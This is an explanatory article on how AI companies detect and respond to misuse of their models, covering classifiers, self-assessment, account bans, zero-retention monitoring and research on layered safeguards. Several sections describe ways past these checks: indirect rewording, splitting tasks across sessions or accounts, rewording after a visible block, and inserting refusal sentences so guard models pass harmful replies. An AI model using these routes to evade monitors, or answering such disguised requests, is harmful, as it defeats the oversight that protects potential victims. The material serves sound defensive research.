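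On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a 1 percent false-positive rate. Nobody verified that each conversation was harmful, so these figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier. A scam that both miss doesn't lower the 78 percent, and a harmful conversation that only self-assessment catches counts as a false positive. The two may miss the same things because Claude learned from a model that did much the same job as the stronger classifier, and may have picked up its blind spots.

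Some of the other evidence is more reassuring. Anthropic removed all examples of fraud from the training data, and self-assessment still caught 80 to 90 percent or more of the fraud in its tests, so it can recognize a category it wasn't trained on. Recall also rose with model size, from about 16 percent for the smallest of four models to 96 percent for the largest, at the same 1 percent false-positive rate. Self-assessment has led to real cases too, including a single API customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US centre for missing and exploited children. Such cases don't show how much serious misuse it misses.

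### Choosing between detectors

| Detector | Added cost | When it can act | What it reads | Separation from the main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Moderate, much lower in stages | Before or during the reply | Request, reply or both | Separate model |
| Probe | Almost none | Before or during the reply | The main model's activations | Small separate classifier that depends on the main model's internals |
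| Prompted general model | Up to double the bill | Before the reply if the user waits, otherwise after | Whatever the company includes, such as full policies | Separate, if the company uses a different model |
| Self-assessment | Under 2 percent | After the reply | The whole conversation so far | None, since the same model does both jobs |

The detectors that cost the least to run also depend most on the model they monitor. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that this dependence is a serious drawback. A small outside classifier may misunderstand a subtle conversation, but it has not already been fooled by the prompt that fooled the main model. In self-assessment, the fooled model judges what it has just done with the attacker's text still in its context.

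Training on conversations in which Claude had already complied should help with this. In the ransomware example, Claude flagged something it had just done, so compliance doesn't always carry over into the assessment. But now that Anthropic has described the technique, attackers can write prompts aimed at the assessment as well as the answer. O'Shei suggests keeping both kinds of check, and Anthropic does use self-assessment in addition to its other classifiers.

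### Why most flags are false

One reader quoted by 凤凰网 objected that a 1 percent false-positive rate would still flag a great many innocent people. This is the same problem as the earlier example of 10,000 requests, on a much larger scale.

Suppose that 1,000 out of 10 million conversations are harmful, and that a detector has 78 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate. It will flag 780 of the harmful conversations and 99,990 of the 9,999,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 780 out of about 100,800, or 0.8 percent.

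Now suppose a second, more thorough detector checks only the flagged conversations, and keeps 90 percent of the true flags and 1 percent of the false ones. That leaves 702 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, which raises precision from 0.8 percent to 41 percent. At two minutes per conversation, a person would need about 3,400 hours to read the first list and about 57 hours to read the second. The second detector misses 78 harmful conversations, in addition to the 220 that the first one missed.

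The second stage may not perform this well in practice. If the first detector wrongly flags a penetration tester's conversation, the second could easily do the same. If the second stage kept 10 percent of the false flags instead of 1 percent, precision would be under 7 percent.

Anthropic has used staged review on a large scale. After it found that its biology classifiers had been off for some contractor traffic for eleven months, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check the affected chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the first stage can still leave many transcripts to review. When Anthropic searched 481 million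 transcripts for misbehaviour by its own models, 9.2 million needed a closer look, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

A false flag in a queue takes some computing time and perhaps a few minutes of a reviewer's attention, although a stranger may read a private conversation. If the same detector blocked conversations, it would interrupt about 100,000 harmless ones to stop 780 harmful ones. Blocking therefore needs a much stricter threshold. At the 0.05 percent flag rate of Anthropic's newer classifiers, 10 million conversations would produce 5,000 blocks. If only 1,000 of those conversations were harmful, at least 4,000 blocks would still be mistakes. A company might accept that to keep people from getting help with a biological weapon, but it would be harder to justify for stopping ordinary spam.

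The threshold can differ between users. Anthropic uses more sensitive filters for people who repeatedly break its rules. This makes sense because if 1 in 10 of a group's conversations were harmful, the detector in the example would be right about 90 percent of the time.

Attackers can also learn from a block that they have been caught. In a test with 24 harmful tasks, Anthropic used self-assessment to block conversations as they happened. The attackers' success rate fell only from 79 to 54 percent, because they could see which message had caused the block and reword it. When self-assessment ran in the background instead, it flagged 21 of 24 attack runs, but by then the successful attackers already had their answers.

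## Logs, account monitoring and bans

A detector that checks one conversation at a time can classify every message correctly and still miss a harmful project. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under fake identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, just as honest applicants do. The provider could recognise the fraud only by comparing many conversations.

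Companies store conversations and search them for patterns because misuse can look harmless in a single exchange. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes many such cases among the operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. A Chinese app studio, for example, advertised its dating apps as fully human but used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas chatted with at least 25,000 real users. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single chat revealed that the studio was deceiving its customers and charging them for it.

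Stored history also lets reviewers see the scale of an operation. One person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to mass-produce fake political news, so a reviewer checking a single account would have seen only a small part of it. An AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different method of extracting the model's reasoning, and then used the successful methods in a larger campaign. One failed attempt means little, but thousands in a row show that someone is studying the safeguards.

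Refusals also become less reliable when a user splits up a task. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building software to spy on people in Iran, but Anthropic found that its safeguards were less consistent when the user spread the work over smaller sessions.

### Research on split tasks

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on transcripts of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In 582 of the transcripts, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests and the agent completes them. The better monitors scored 0.95 at telling these from harmless transcripts. A score of 1 means that a monitor always rates a harmful transcript as more suspicious than a harmless one, and 0.5 means that it is guessing.

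The monitors did much worse at timing their flags. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that completed the user's goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 would help an investigator but come too late to protect the victim. A flag at message 1 would also be mistimed, because nothing harmful has happened yet and stopping the agent would interrupt ordinary work.

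Even the high overall scores may not carry over to a real service. The test allowed monitors to flag up to 10 percent of harmless transcripts, which would mean about a million false flags in the earlier example of 10 million conversations. A company would need a much stricter threshold, which would catch fewer attacks. A model also wrote the agent's replies and simulated the tool results, so the transcripts may be tidier than real misuse.

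Each of those attacks took place within one transcript. *Magnet* (2026) presents a method for detecting harmful tasks spread over separate conversations. It tracks what a user has become able to do rather than what the user claims to intend. Suppose a harmful tool needs four components, and a user gets help with each in a separate conversation. No conversation contains the whole tool, but a record kept under the user's ID would show all four components. The method assumes the person keeps using the same account.

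*TwinGate* (2026) drops that assumption and links requests by their meaning, for services that cannot tell which accounts belong together. False positives are a common problem with this approach because two strangers can ask related questions for unrelated reasons. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed that without reliable ways to link identities, a monitor cannot both stop persistent attackers who split up their tasks and keep false blocks rare. Knowing which accounts belong to the same person therefore matters at least as much as having a better detector.

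### From a flag to a ban

An investigation often starts with an automated flag, but it can also start with a tip. Anthropic learned of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group. Anthropic's staff also search stored activity directly. They once searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states that Anthropic considers adversaries, and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

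Investigators then look for other accounts run by the same people. Anthropic linked a second group of accounts to a Chinese surveillance contractor because it shared infrastructure with the first. These searches can bring in a lot of harmless activity. Anthropic banned nine accounts that it tied to a Russian team building software for attack drones, although only one showed weapons work and the other eight showed only ordinary freelance work.

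The text of a request may not show what the activity is for, so a person has to work it out. Investigators compare conversations with news reports, public records and material on social media. Users sometimes reveal useful information by accident. For example, people working for Iranian propaganda bodies hid their location when they signed up, then named their employers and job titles in their chats.

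Once investigators are confident enough, Anthropic can ban the accounts and the organisation behind them. It usually also builds new detectors for the behaviour it found, because it expects some of the same people to return. It may pass identifying details to other AI companies, social networks or governments.

Reporting child abuse material is more routine. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. About 84 percent came from software that compares uploaded files with known abuse images, and a match needs little interpretation. Violent conversations require much more judgement, because the same words could come from someone planning an attack or someone writing a novel.

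It is less clear what happens to an account after a classifier blocks a single request. Anthropic says it may warn, suspend or ban users who break its policies, but does not specify in its published summary of enforcement whether a real-time block counts as a violation. A block can at least lead to an investigation, as it did in one of the biology cases below.

### What bans changed

Anthropic's September report describes a group in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile programmes. The group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write and test guidance software, with some copies of Claude writing code and others reviewing it. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but others got through, partly because the group hid its goals and divided the work between sessions.

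Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development. By then the group had test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. The ban ended the group's access to Claude, which it had used for software engineering, but it had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline and doesn't need Claude.

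In May 2026, a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which can cause weeks of severe pain and fever, better at spreading and evading immunity. Such work can support vaccine development, and Anthropic does not allege that the scientists meant harm. But the application listed a military research institute as the site of the work, so Anthropic staff investigated even though the classifier had blocked every exchange connected to the request.

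Investigators found a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. It sent their requests through a service with zero data retention, which hid the content of the requests. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the networks that carried the traffic, and told governments and other AI labs. The operator was back within days. The platform later sent biology requests to more permissive models, while Claude went on to help edit some of the chikungunya project's research documents. The classifier had worked on the original request, and the investigation had revealed far more than the classifier could, but the ban only briefly interrupted the platform.

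A third operation was much less dangerous. One person used Claude to write batches of 50 political posts that looked like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary Kenyans. Many praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic found the account after a tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform. The posts had circulated only among fake accounts and local influencers on one social network and had not reached a real audience. Anthropic removed the account and the organisation behind it, and built a detector for the same pattern. It has not reported whether the person moved to another tool.

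OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes a similar problem with a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. A ban from ChatGPT would deprive such an operator of only one tool among several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also covers scam networks that used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and more like a native speaker's. The scammers then used other services to reach their victims, so chat logs show the preparation better than the damage. Tips between companies help because each company sees a different part of the operation.

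Other bans come after a system is in use. A consultant in Mali used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped further design work on Claude but did not affect the finished platform, which runs on local computers with a local AI model.

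Anthropic found these cases and chose to publish them, and it describes them as notable rather than typical. They show that stored history can expose operations that would not be apparent from a single conversation. The share of such operations that Anthropic finds cannot be estimated from these cases, because nobody knows how many it missed.

### What the ban figures show

Anthropic's enforcement figures cover far more accounts than its threat reports. The last two half-years look very different.

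| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 1,000 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 36 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 35 | 10.6 |

Bans rose almost eightfold from the total that Anthropic reported for the second half of 2025. The increase could be due to more misuse, better detection, more Claude users or stricter enforcement. The figures don't separate these causes or break the bans down by the rule that users broke.

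One operator can also control many accounts. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Moonshot accessed Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If a banned operator opens ten new accounts and loses all of them, the number of banned accounts rises by ten even though the operator is still active. A rising count could therefore reflect successful enforcement or a failure to keep the same people out, so it is a poor measure of safety on its own.

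Banned users were about as likely to appeal in both periods, but Anthropic reversed its decision more than three times as often in 2026. A larger share of the bans may have been mistakes, reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes, or more of the people with good grounds may have appealed. Anthropic may also have decided some appeals in the half-year after it received them, so the appeals and reversals counted in each period may not match exactly.

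If all 42,000 reversals were of bans from the same half-year, 0.37 percent of that period's bans would have been reversed. That is a lower limit on the rate of mistaken bans, which could be much higher because wrongly banned users may not know how to appeal or may switch to a competitor instead. Anthropic could get a better estimate by having people review a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed.

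### Monitoring without keeping the data

All of this depends on having a history to search, and most of that history is not kept under a zero data retention contract. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want these contracts because they handle confidential information. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its rules. It could therefore see that an account had triggered many flags, but staff normally could not read the requests.

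Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule for its strongest models to close this gap. To reassure customers, it logs every time a reviewer opens a conversation, and reviewers cannot alter the log. Many customers, especially those in regulated industries, accepted the security argument but still had trouble using a model that stored their data.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, proposed a compromise designed with more than 100 customers. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the new system entered public beta in November.

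Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keeps prompts and responses in cloud storage that the customer controls, and the customer can encrypt them with its own keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons, and for signs of stolen customer login details. If they find a suspicious pattern, they send the customer's security team a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The team can check the alert against the stored conversations. According to Pogorelec, employees of Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read those conversations.

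This design works best when the customer is the victim. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties for a month using stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model on someone's account. To the provider, the attacks appeared to come from the keys' rightful owners. A company alerted to such activity has a strong reason to act. It also knows what its employees are supposed to be doing, so its reviewers may clear false alarms faster than Anthropic's could.

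The design is much weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse. The platform that served the chikungunya researchers was already using zero retention to hide their requests. If a similar organisation qualified for the new system, the alert would go to the people it was about. Anthropic decides which organisations are eligible, which lowers this risk, but it has to judge them correctly in advance. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's staff traced one blocked request to the people behind it. This would be harder under the new system because staff could not read the conversations.

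Even an honest customer has to respond to the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers' security teams now have to staff the alert queue themselves. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what the company will do if a customer leaves an alert unread.

In August, OpenAI began testing a different arrangement called Private Safety Processing, which lets customers keep their data on their own systems or have OpenAI store it under encryption keys the customer controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without exposing the prompts or responses. OpenAI would at least learn that something had happened, even if the customer did nothing about it.

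Both systems still have to connect activity to the right person or organisation. When Anthropic detects signs of resold access or use from an unsupported country, it can require a user to prove their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. These checks make it harder for banned users to return, but some operators use false identities, and activity on a stolen key appears to come from its innocent owner.

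### Tumbler Ridge

Better detection is only useful if someone acts on it, and deciding how to act can be hard. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

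Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed the sequence in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account, but OpenAI decided against a referral because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

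Some employees reportedly disagreed. The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some staff took the shooter's conversations about gun violence as a sign of real intent, and that several urged senior leaders to alert the police. OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), but O'Leary's letter does not mention a disagreement. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

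The monitoring had found the account more than seven months before the attack, but the ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, even though it had a system for detecting banned users who return. OpenAI then shared details of that account with the police.

Nobody can know whether a referral to the police would have prevented the shooting. They might have found grounds to intervene, or they might have spoken to her and left. But a referral would have let them investigate her life outside ChatGPT and decide whether to intervene, whereas a ban could only limit her use of it.

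Referring every violent conversation to the police also has drawbacks. OpenAI's threshold for referral at the time was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson that criticises the company's decision. The article also relays OpenAI's concern that unannounced police visits could distress young people. With hundreds of millions of users, even a low rate of mistaken referrals could send officers to many people who were never going to hurt anyone.

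OpenAI has since lowered the threshold for considering a referral. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. The company also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users and periodically review the thresholds of its automated systems.

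OpenAI had begun revising the criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, which was also before the shooting. A lower threshold has no effect on accounts that reviewers closed under the old one unless someone reviews them again, and OpenAI does not promise in the letter to do that. It also does not disclose how many users it refers to the police or how many of those referrals turn out to be justified.

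## Whether monitors catch what refusals miss

Companies combine refusals, classifiers and later monitoring in the hope that each will catch what the others miss. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of 1,000 harmful requests, and a monitor flags 90 percent of the same 1,000. The model answers 100 of them. If the monitor flags 90 percent of those 100 too, only 10 are answered without being flagged.

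But the monitor's 90 percent catch rate is an average over all 1,000 requests, including the 900 that the model refuses. If the 100 requests the monitor misses are the same 100 the model answers, all 100 get through and the monitor has prevented nothing. The figure of 10 depends on the two failing independently, meaning that the monitor is as likely to miss a request the model refuses as one it answers.

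Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two safeguards that see the same request:

share that passes both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of requests that each safeguard lets through on its own, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If ρ is 0, the second term disappears, leaving the product of the two shares. In the example, 37 requests would get through instead of 10 if the correlation were 0.3.

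### The same requests in three wordings

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested the independence assumption in September 2026 on 647 harmful requests from three public test sets. An AI model reworded each request into indirect, direct and blunt versions, which ask for the same thing but differ in how openly they state the harmful aim. Two AI judges checked that the intent had not changed, and two people who reviewed 100 of the three-version sets agreed in at least 97 cases.

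Karne gave each version to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, eight times and counted the version as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in at least one softer form.

Two automated graders compared those answers with the original requests, and for 86 percent of the 344 requests, both found at least one harmful answer. Human annotators who read 200 of the answers rated nearly all of them harmful.

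Karne then ran seven monitors on the requests. Four were text classifiers known as guards, and two were probes on Gemma's activations. The seventh, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each monitor to flag 1 percent of 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts.

Recall on answered requests counts only the harmful requests that the model would answer. For the indirect versions, the table compares this with recall on refused requests. The last column shows, for each monitor, how many of the 344 requests had a wording that Gemma answered and the monitor missed.

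| Monitor | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Ratio | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.63 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 153 |
| WildGuard | 0.63 | 0.47 | 1.4 | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.55 | 0.26 | 2.1 | 245 |
| Attention probe | 0.71 | 0.22 | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 0.66 | 0.24 | 2.8 | 261 |
| Linear probe | 0.67 | 0.21 | 3.2 | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 6.4 | 321 |

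Every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94 percent of all direct requests but only 4 percent of the indirect ones that Gemma answered. The best guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, caught refused and answered indirect requests at nearly the same rate, but it caught refused direct requests twice as often as answered ones.

Of the indirect requests, Gemma answered 52.6 percent and Qwen3Guard flagged 40 percent. If the two failed independently, 31.6 percent of the requests (0.526 × 0.60), or about 204, would be both answered and unflagged. But Qwen3Guard flagged only 26 percent of the requests Gemma answered, so the actual share was 38.9 percent (0.526 × 0.74), or about 252 requests. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between the two failures.

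Most of those 252 requests would have got through even if the two safeguards had failed independently, because indirect wording weakens both. On the blunt versions, Gemma answered 1.9 percent and Qwen3Guard missed about 1 percent. Multiplying the two rates gives an expected total of less than one request getting past both, but three did. A company that tested its safeguards only on blunt requests would conclude that almost nothing passes both, and would not find the 252 that pass when worded indirectly.

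When Karne split the requests into eight kinds of harm, the four guards together caught refused requests more often than answered ones in every category. This suggests that the gap doesn't arise only because Gemma answered requests on milder subjects and the guards flagged the more serious ones. The results were similar for a second model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. It refused 470 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly, and the best guard missed 195 of those.

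### Why the misses overlap

Karne argues that the model and the monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Researchers can estimate how harmful a model judges a request to be by comparing its activations on that request with its activations on text known to be harmful or harmless. By this measure, the same request scored as less harmful in both Gemma and Qwen3Guard when its wording was softer.

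Karne also changed Qwen3Guard's activations directly. While the guard read indirect requests that Gemma answers, Karne added the average difference between the guard's activations on blunt and indirect versions. The text stayed the same, but the guard flagged 100 percent of the requests, up from 26 percent. A random change of the same size had no effect. A change calculated from harmless requests, reworded in the same three ways, raised the share to 96 percent, which suggests that the guard was reacting to bluntness itself. This was a single experiment on one guard, so other monitors may work differently.

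If wording is the problem, training might fix it. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Training on all three wordings of each harmful request raised recall on answered indirect requests from 0.24 to 0.98. But only the harmful training examples were worded indirectly, and the guard now flagged 16 percent of indirectly worded harmless requests. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data cut that to 1.1 percent but lowered recall to 0.89.

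After retraining, the guard flagged 9.4 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest that contain alarming words, up from 0.4 percent. More training on similar harmless prompts, with a penalty for drifting from the original guard's outputs, reduced this to 4.8 percent, with recall at 0.88.

The 0.89 figure is probably inflated, since the test requests came from the same rewording process as the training ones. On 24 other test sets, average recall rose only from 0.44 to 0.55. Adding 1,350 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts to the training data, a common way to reduce false positives, erased that gain. Many of those prompts are indirect, so the guard apparently learned that indirect wording is safe.

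### Adding more monitors

Karne also tried every pair of the seven monitors, flagging a request if either one did. A pair produces more false positives than one monitor, so a fair comparison requires each to flag less, until together they flag 1 percent of ordinary prompts. At that rate, no pair beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone, which missed 153 of the 344 requests. The best pair missed 163, and all seven together missed 184. Averaging two monitors' scores helped in only one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133.

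In 15 of the 21 pairs, both monitors missed the same request more often than expected if their misses were independent, but the excess was never more than 23 requests. Even with independent misses, the best pair would have missed 149 requests, only slightly fewer than the single guard. The limit on false positives therefore did more to cancel the benefit of a second monitor than the correlation did.

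Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against attackers who adapt to them. They used Vicuna-7B, an old model with weak safety training, and ran an automated search for prompts that would defeat each safeguard on 100 harmful requests. Most of the safeguards barely helped, but a guard classifier cut the attack's success rate from 74 to 3 percent. A different kind of attack got past the classifier 19 percent of the time.

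Among pairs that did not include the guard, failures correlated at 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguard correlated at 0.62, so much of the overlap seems to exist because some harmful requests are easier to get answered whatever safeguard is in place, rather than because the safeguards share a weakness. This is still a problem for a company, because a second layer adds less when both layers fail on the easy requests.

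Testing safeguards one at a time also made the combination look better than it was. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six weaker safeguards together and succeeded 57 percent of the time, compared with the 47 percent predicted from the requests on which all six had failed separately. The combination still did better than the strongest of the six, which let through 65 percent when used alone. But all seven safeguards together refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused.

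Safeguards may combine better when they work in different ways. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on actions that AI agents propose, such as deleting a database. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 percent of the dangerous actions. Together they missed 5.2 percent, although they would have missed only 1.1 percent if their errors were independent. When Yang paired one judge with a list of 174 fixed text patterns, the two together missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected from independent errors.

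That result is biased in favour of the patterns, because their developers had tuned or corrected them on most of the same test cases. On outside cases, the patterns missed 53 percent of dangerous actions, and their failures overlapped more with the judges' failures. The tests also didn't include anyone trying to evade the checks.

Yang also found that improving one safeguard's score may not improve the whole system. Adding patterns for cloud computing cut the list's miss rate by a fifth, but the new patterns caught none of the dangerous actions that three AI judges had missed.

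### Monitors that misread refusals

Monitors that read whole conversations can also flag those in which the model refuses a harmful request. Pramod and colleagues made copies of their harmful agent transcripts, changing each so that the agent refuses at the point where it had begun to do harm. Most of the models they tested as monitors flagged 28 to 48 percent of these copies, well above the test's 10 percent limit for harmless transcripts. The monitors were reacting to the request, even though the agent had declined it.

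Karne argues that a flag adds nothing if the model would have refused anyway. Such a flag doesn't help prevent the answer, so a monitor's recall on refused requests isn't evidence that it stops dangerous answers. Refused requests can still help a company spot accounts that probe its safeguards.

Guard models that check replies can pass a harmful reply because it contains a refusal, even if the reply goes on to provide the harmful material. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traces this mistake to the training data. One widely used dataset contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled unharmful, so a guard model trained on it can learn to treat refusal language as a sign that a reply is safe.

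Feng and colleagues inserted a sentence of refusal into harmful replies, left the rest unchanged, and tested nine guards on them. They tried three such sentences at the start of each reply. For WildGuard, the worst guard, at least one of the three refusals changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful in 37.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.7 percent for neutral sentences. On a second test set, with the refusal at the end of the reply, the figure was 59.4 percent. The refusals hardly affected two guards trained on more varied examples of safe replies.

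Switching off a small share of the internal components in seven guards reduced their average error from 16.4 to 3.4 percent, with little effect on their normal accuracy. This weakness may matter more as models learn to give partial answers that open by stating what they will leave out. If such an answer includes too much, a guard with this weakness might let it through.

### What output checks and account history could add

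Karne tested open-weight models and guards on single requests in English. The results do not give a miss rate for Claude or ChatGPT, whose developers use their own detectors. They also provide little evidence about biology, where companies use some of their strongest classifiers, because Karne dropped 29 requests, most of them biological, that the rewording model refused. All seven monitors checked only the request, not the model's response.

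Checking the reply might catch some of what these monitors missed, since a vaguely worded request can still get an explicit answer. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected 41,944 replies from seven open-weight models. Prompt labels agreed with reply labels only 50.5 percent of the time, mostly because models had replied safely to prompts labelled malicious.

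The best classifier scored 0.885 when it saw the model's reply and 0.05 when it didn't, on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.04. This gap exaggerates the benefit of seeing the reply, because the classifier had learned to expect one. Four other classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.71 with the reply and 0.38 to 0.51 without it. Most of the benefit came from the first third of the reply, so a system could stop many harmful answers early, although an attacker could try to push the harmful part towards the end.

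Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) studied 1,250 human-labelled exchanges in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*. Of the 141 harmful replies, 32 followed prompts that the labellers considered safe, so a perfect check on prompts would still have missed them. None of the 32 was in the most severe category.

Replies were also harder to judge than prompts. GPT-5, grading with written definitions and examples, found 92 percent of the harmful content in prompts but only 48 percent in replies. Its flags on replies were wrong 77 percent of the time, often because it mistook educational explanations for harmful content. A classifier trained for the job might do better, but checking replies does not solve the problem by itself.

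Staged checks could ease the limit on false positives that made stacking disappointing, because a first flag only triggers a closer check. In Karne's tests, WildGuard's misses fell from 177 to 39 of the 344 when it was allowed to flag 10 percent of ordinary prompts. A second stage might have the same trouble with indirect wording, however.

In tests by Pramod and colleagues, a monitor that saw the whole conversation caught 96 percent of harmful tasks that had been split into parts, while one that saw only the current message caught 78 percent.

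Account history might also help with the 344 requests that Gemma refused only when they were worded bluntly, though Karne did not test this. If someone asks bluntly, gets a refusal and then softens the wording, the blunt version stays in the account's record. Five of the seven monitors flagged at least 94 percent of the blunt requests, so a company could check that person's next few requests more closely. This would not catch someone who words the request indirectly from the start or opens a new account after the refusal.

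## What deters misuse

Some people never attempt misuse because they expect to fail or get caught. Economists usually model this as a calculation. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, describes a car thief who holds back when

P × J + C > (1 − P) × B

Here P is the chance of getting caught, J is the penalty, C is the cost and effort of the theft, and B is what the car is worth to the thief. A thief who gets caught loses the car, so the expected gain is B times the chance of getting away with it.

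If an AI company bans a user after answering a harmful request, the user still has the answer. Suppose a fraudster expects to make $1,000 from a scam that takes $100 worth of effort, and can replace a banned account for $50. Even if a ban is certain, the total cost is only $150, so the scam is still profitable. But if the fraudster also sees a 5 percent chance of prosecution and would pay $20,000 to avoid being prosecuted, the expected cost rises by $1,000 to $1,150, which is more than the scam would make.

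Deterrence depends on how likely fraudsters think they are to get caught. A secret monitor therefore can't deter a scam, at least until bans begin and banned users tell others, while an announced monitor can deter people it has never flagged.

### Hidden trackers and visible locks

Car theft is a good test of this idea. LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. Police switch it on after the owner reports the car stolen. Nothing on the outside of a car shows whether it has one, so a thief who knows about LoJack has to treat every car as a risk.

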